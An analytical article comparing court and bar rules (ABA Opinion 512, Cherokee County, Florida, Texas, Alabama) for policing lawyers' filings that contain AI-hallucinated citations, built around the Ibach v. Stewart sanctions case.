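The Alabama State Bar gives the docket number of *Ibach v. Stewart* as SC-2024-0678, but the number on the court's opinion is SC-2025-0106. The copy on the bar's website still has the wrong number, and the bar's page for the opinion has no correction notice.

The name and date are right, so a reader can still find the decision. A careful reader might also question the year in the docket number, because the circuit court did not rule against the grandchildren until December 30, 2024.

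In the same paragraph, the bar writes that the brief in *Mata v. Avianca* cited "more than a dozen" cases generated by ChatGPT. That figure is also doubtful, since Chief Judge Elrod put the number of nonexistent cases at seven. The bar would have caught the first error by looking up *Ibach* before publication, as it tells lawyers to do with AI-generated citations, but neither error affects its advice.

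### Whether familiar tools need less checking

Alabama's bar relies heavily on Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024 by the American Bar Association (ABA), a national body that publishes model conduct rules for the states. One passage seems to relax the duty to verify. The ABA wrote that using a generative AI tool designed for law, or for a discrete legal task like generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review," particularly where the lawyer's earlier experience with the tool "provides a reasonable basis for relying on its results."

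Mississippi's bar copied that passage into its Ethics Opinion 267 and told lawyers to "trust but verify." A National Law Review article, *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026), called this guidance wrong. It argued that under the ABA's wording, a lawyer who has used a legal research product for some time and has never seen it invent a case could reasonably conclude that he may check less. Yet the ABA described these tools as "a rapidly moving target" and cited Magesh and colleagues, who found that commercial legal tools still hallucinate.

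The criticism is slightly unfair to the ABA, because its example is generating ideas, and a lawyer who asks a program for possible arguments and then researches them himself has little to verify. But the passage also covers any tool "designed specifically for the practice of law," which includes the research products most likely to supply citations.

Test results from Liu and colleagues support the critics. The best ChatGPT model they tested got 1.23% of its case citations wrong. At that rate, a lawyer who had checked 50 citations would have about a 54% chance of having found no false ones. He could infer very little about the next brief from that experience, and even less if he had not been checking all along.

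The ABA also gives the example of a lawyer who uses a program to summarize a large set of contracts. If the summaries of a smaller sample prove accurate, the lawyer may not need to review the rest by hand. The National Law Review article objects that this leaves out how much is at stake, whether the sample is representative and whether the software has changed since the test. Sampling can be sensible when a few mistakes are tolerable, but it is a poor way to check a brief because a single invented case can lead to a penalty.

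Alabama's bar did not repeat the passage. Hall could hardly have relied on it anyway, because he told the court that the errors in the two articles came from his first use of an AI research tool.

### Requiring lawyers to disclose AI use

Some courts have added their own rules. The Superior Court of Cherokee County, Georgia, requires lawyers and people representing themselves to disclose any use of AI to prepare, draft or review a filing, and to certify that their citations are accurate. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026) reported the order on October 7. According to Ropes & Gray, a judge in Fulton County, Georgia, issued a similar order in July 2025 that also requires lawyers to name the tools they used.

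The Cherokee judges were reacting to a murder case in Clayton County, where a prosecutor had used AI to draft briefs and a proposed order. The Georgia Supreme Court found citations to nonexistent cases in the prosecution's filings and in the trial court's order. Disclosure could help because a judge who knows that AI wrote a draft has a reason to check it before signing.

It would have done much less in *Ibach*. Full disclosure might have led the court to start checking earlier, but Bruce's lawyers found the false authorities in the opening brief without being told about AI. In the reply, Hall disclosed using an AI tool, though only in connection with the two articles, and he still cited nine nonexistent cases.

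Disclosure will also become less informative as AI spreads. If nearly every brief carries the same notice, judges can't use it to decide which ones to check. Lawyers can also easily leave the notice out, and those with something to hide may be the most likely to do so. But a false denial gives the court a clear reason to punish, as it did in *Jackson Hospital* and *Miller*.

Cherokee's order also covers using AI to "review" a filing, so a lawyer who writes a brief without AI and then runs it through an automatic citation checker must disclose that. If lawyers think the disclosure makes judges suspicious, some will skip a check that could have caught their mistakes.

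### Requiring lawyers to vouch for their authorities

Florida moved away from requiring disclosure of AI use in court filings in 2026. That January, the Miami-Dade County courts began requiring disclosure for filings prepared with generative AI, as county judge Benjamin explained in *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*. Other Florida circuits had similar orders. The Supreme Court of Florida called the orders reasonable but objected to the "patchwork" they created, and replaced them with a statewide rule in *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026).

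Since June 15, anyone who signs a filing in a Florida court represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited." The rule covers lawyers and people representing themselves, whether or not they used AI. A judge can respond to a violation with a reprimand, contempt, attorney fees or dismissal, among other penalties, after giving the signer notice and a chance to be heard. Local courts may no longer set their own requirements for AI disclosures or certificates, although they can still warn people about the risks.

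The new part of the rule is stricter than an older part, under which signers vouch for the grounds of a document only "to the best of" their knowledge, information and belief. The new part has no such qualification, so Hall would have broken it with each of the 14 nonexistent cases even if he believed they were real.

Read literally, the rule also covers innocent mistakes. A citation missing its "3d", like the one in McCool's opinion, is inaccurate, and the State Bar's wrong docket number might be too if it appeared in a brief. Under the rule, Florida judges "may" impose sanctions, so they can ignore such mistakes.

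It is harder to say whether the amendment covers false quotations and misdescribed cases. *Ex parte James* exists, and Hall gave its correct location, but he cited this school-funding case for a rule about trustees. Whether it was "accurately cited" depends on how broadly the phrase is read. The blog post *a positive step* (2026) argues that the amendment addresses finding an authority but not its relevance. It adds that Florida's separate candor rule applies only to what a lawyer does "knowingly," so neither rule could end up covering an unintentional misstatement of a holding.

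Texas has proposed broader wording. In June 2025 its chief justice, Jimmy Blacklock, said that banning AI in legal proceedings was "on the table," according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Chief Justice Open to Banning AI Across State Courts* (2025). A year later, the Supreme Court of Texas proposed a much milder rule in its *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026). Signers would represent that they had verified a filing's accuracy, including that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated." A matching appellate rule would also cover citations to the trial record.

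The Supreme Court of Texas expected the changes to take effect on October 1, 2026. As of September 4, however, its *Rules Advisories* listed only the preliminary version, and no final order appears to be public.

The Texas wording fits Hall's errors better than Florida's does. It expressly covers false quotations, and "fabricated" distinguishes an invented case from a typing mistake better than "inaccurate" does. The drafters also say they don't intend to regulate disputes about what a real case means. Hall's use of *Kennedy v. Western Sizzlin Corp.* illustrates the difference. Lawyers can disagree about why the court reversed the summary judgment in that case, but the objection Hall described does not appear in the decision.

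This table applies each approach to the errors in the two briefs. The last column refers mainly to Rule 1.1.

| Hall's errors | Cherokee County | Florida | Texas proposal | Alabama's existing duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nonexistent cases | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 14 real sources with false quotations | Depends on what "accuracy" means | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| 7 real sources that do not support the point | Depends on what "accuracy" means | Probably not covered | Covered, except for real disputes about meaning | Covered |
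| Lawyer must disclose AI use | Yes | No | No | No |

Other states have written rules that apply only to people who use AI. New York requires them to understand the tool's limits and keep fictitious authorities out of their filings (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*). Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut similarly requires them to verify AI-produced citations and evidence independently, with penalties that can end a case.

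Rules of this kind lead to arguments about where an error came from. The Alabama court never determined whether AI caused all of Hall's errors. A court in Florida or Texas wouldn't need to, because citing a nonexistent case breaks those states' rules regardless of who or what invented it.

### Whether new rules add anything

Critics of new rules argue that lawyers already have to check their work. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed its output. An article in the Texas Lawbook called the plan largely redundant and warned of "satellite litigation," meaning side disputes about the certifications. The court did not adopt the plan.

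*Ibach* supports the first half of that argument. Hall's existing duties covered every kind of error in his briefs, and the Alabama Supreme Court penalized him without an AI rule. A signed certification probably would not have made him look up his cases either, since he had just promised in writing that the mistake would not recur. Lawyers in federal court already vouch for their legal arguments when they sign a filing under Rule 11, and the lawyers in *Mata* still submitted fabricated cases.

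A requirement to link each citation to a copy of the decision might have worked better, because Hall could not have complied without finding the cases. Such a rule would need exceptions for decisions missing from free databases. The lawyer would still have to check the quotations, but that takes much less effort with the text already open.

A rule listing penalties, as Florida's does, would have given the Alabama court clear authority to award attorney fees for false citations without first deciding whether the appeal was frivolous. It would not have settled Justice Mendheim's objection to the double costs, because Florida's rule does not specify who receives the money.

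Texas's proposal might have mattered more to Laurie and Mark. It would require penalties to be proportionate, and before dismissing a case, a court would have to try lesser penalties or explain why they would not be enough. Under it, McCool would have had to explain why the other penalties were not enough without dismissal. He could have borrowed Cook's reasoning, but he would also have had to consider affirming the judgment instead.

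### The justices' call for amendments

Three of the nine justices are on record in favor of amending Alabama's civil and criminal procedure rules to address penalties for misusing AI. Justice Mendheim suggested the change. Justice McCool, joined by Chief Justice Stewart, supported it and wrote that the problem deserved "special attention" from the court and its rules committees.

The court does not appear to have acted on the suggestion as of early December 2026. Its most recent public orders amending the relevant rules predate *Ibach*. On March 26, the Supreme Court of Alabama (2026) amended civil Rules 6 and 59(a). On April 16, eight days before the decision, it amended appellate Rule 29 and added a comment to Rule 34.

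The court can amend its rules quickly. The Alabama Appellate Courts' *Rule Changes* includes a March 2024 order that amended four appellate rules with immediate effect. A rule on AI would probably take longer, since the justices disagree about some of the penalties it would have to cover.

Changing only the civil and criminal rules would also miss cases like Hall's, because the appellate rules govern briefs in the Alabama Supreme Court. Mendheim's separate suggestions about appellate Rules 38 and 25A would only partly fix this. Texas avoided the problem by proposing nearly the same language for its trial and appellate courts.
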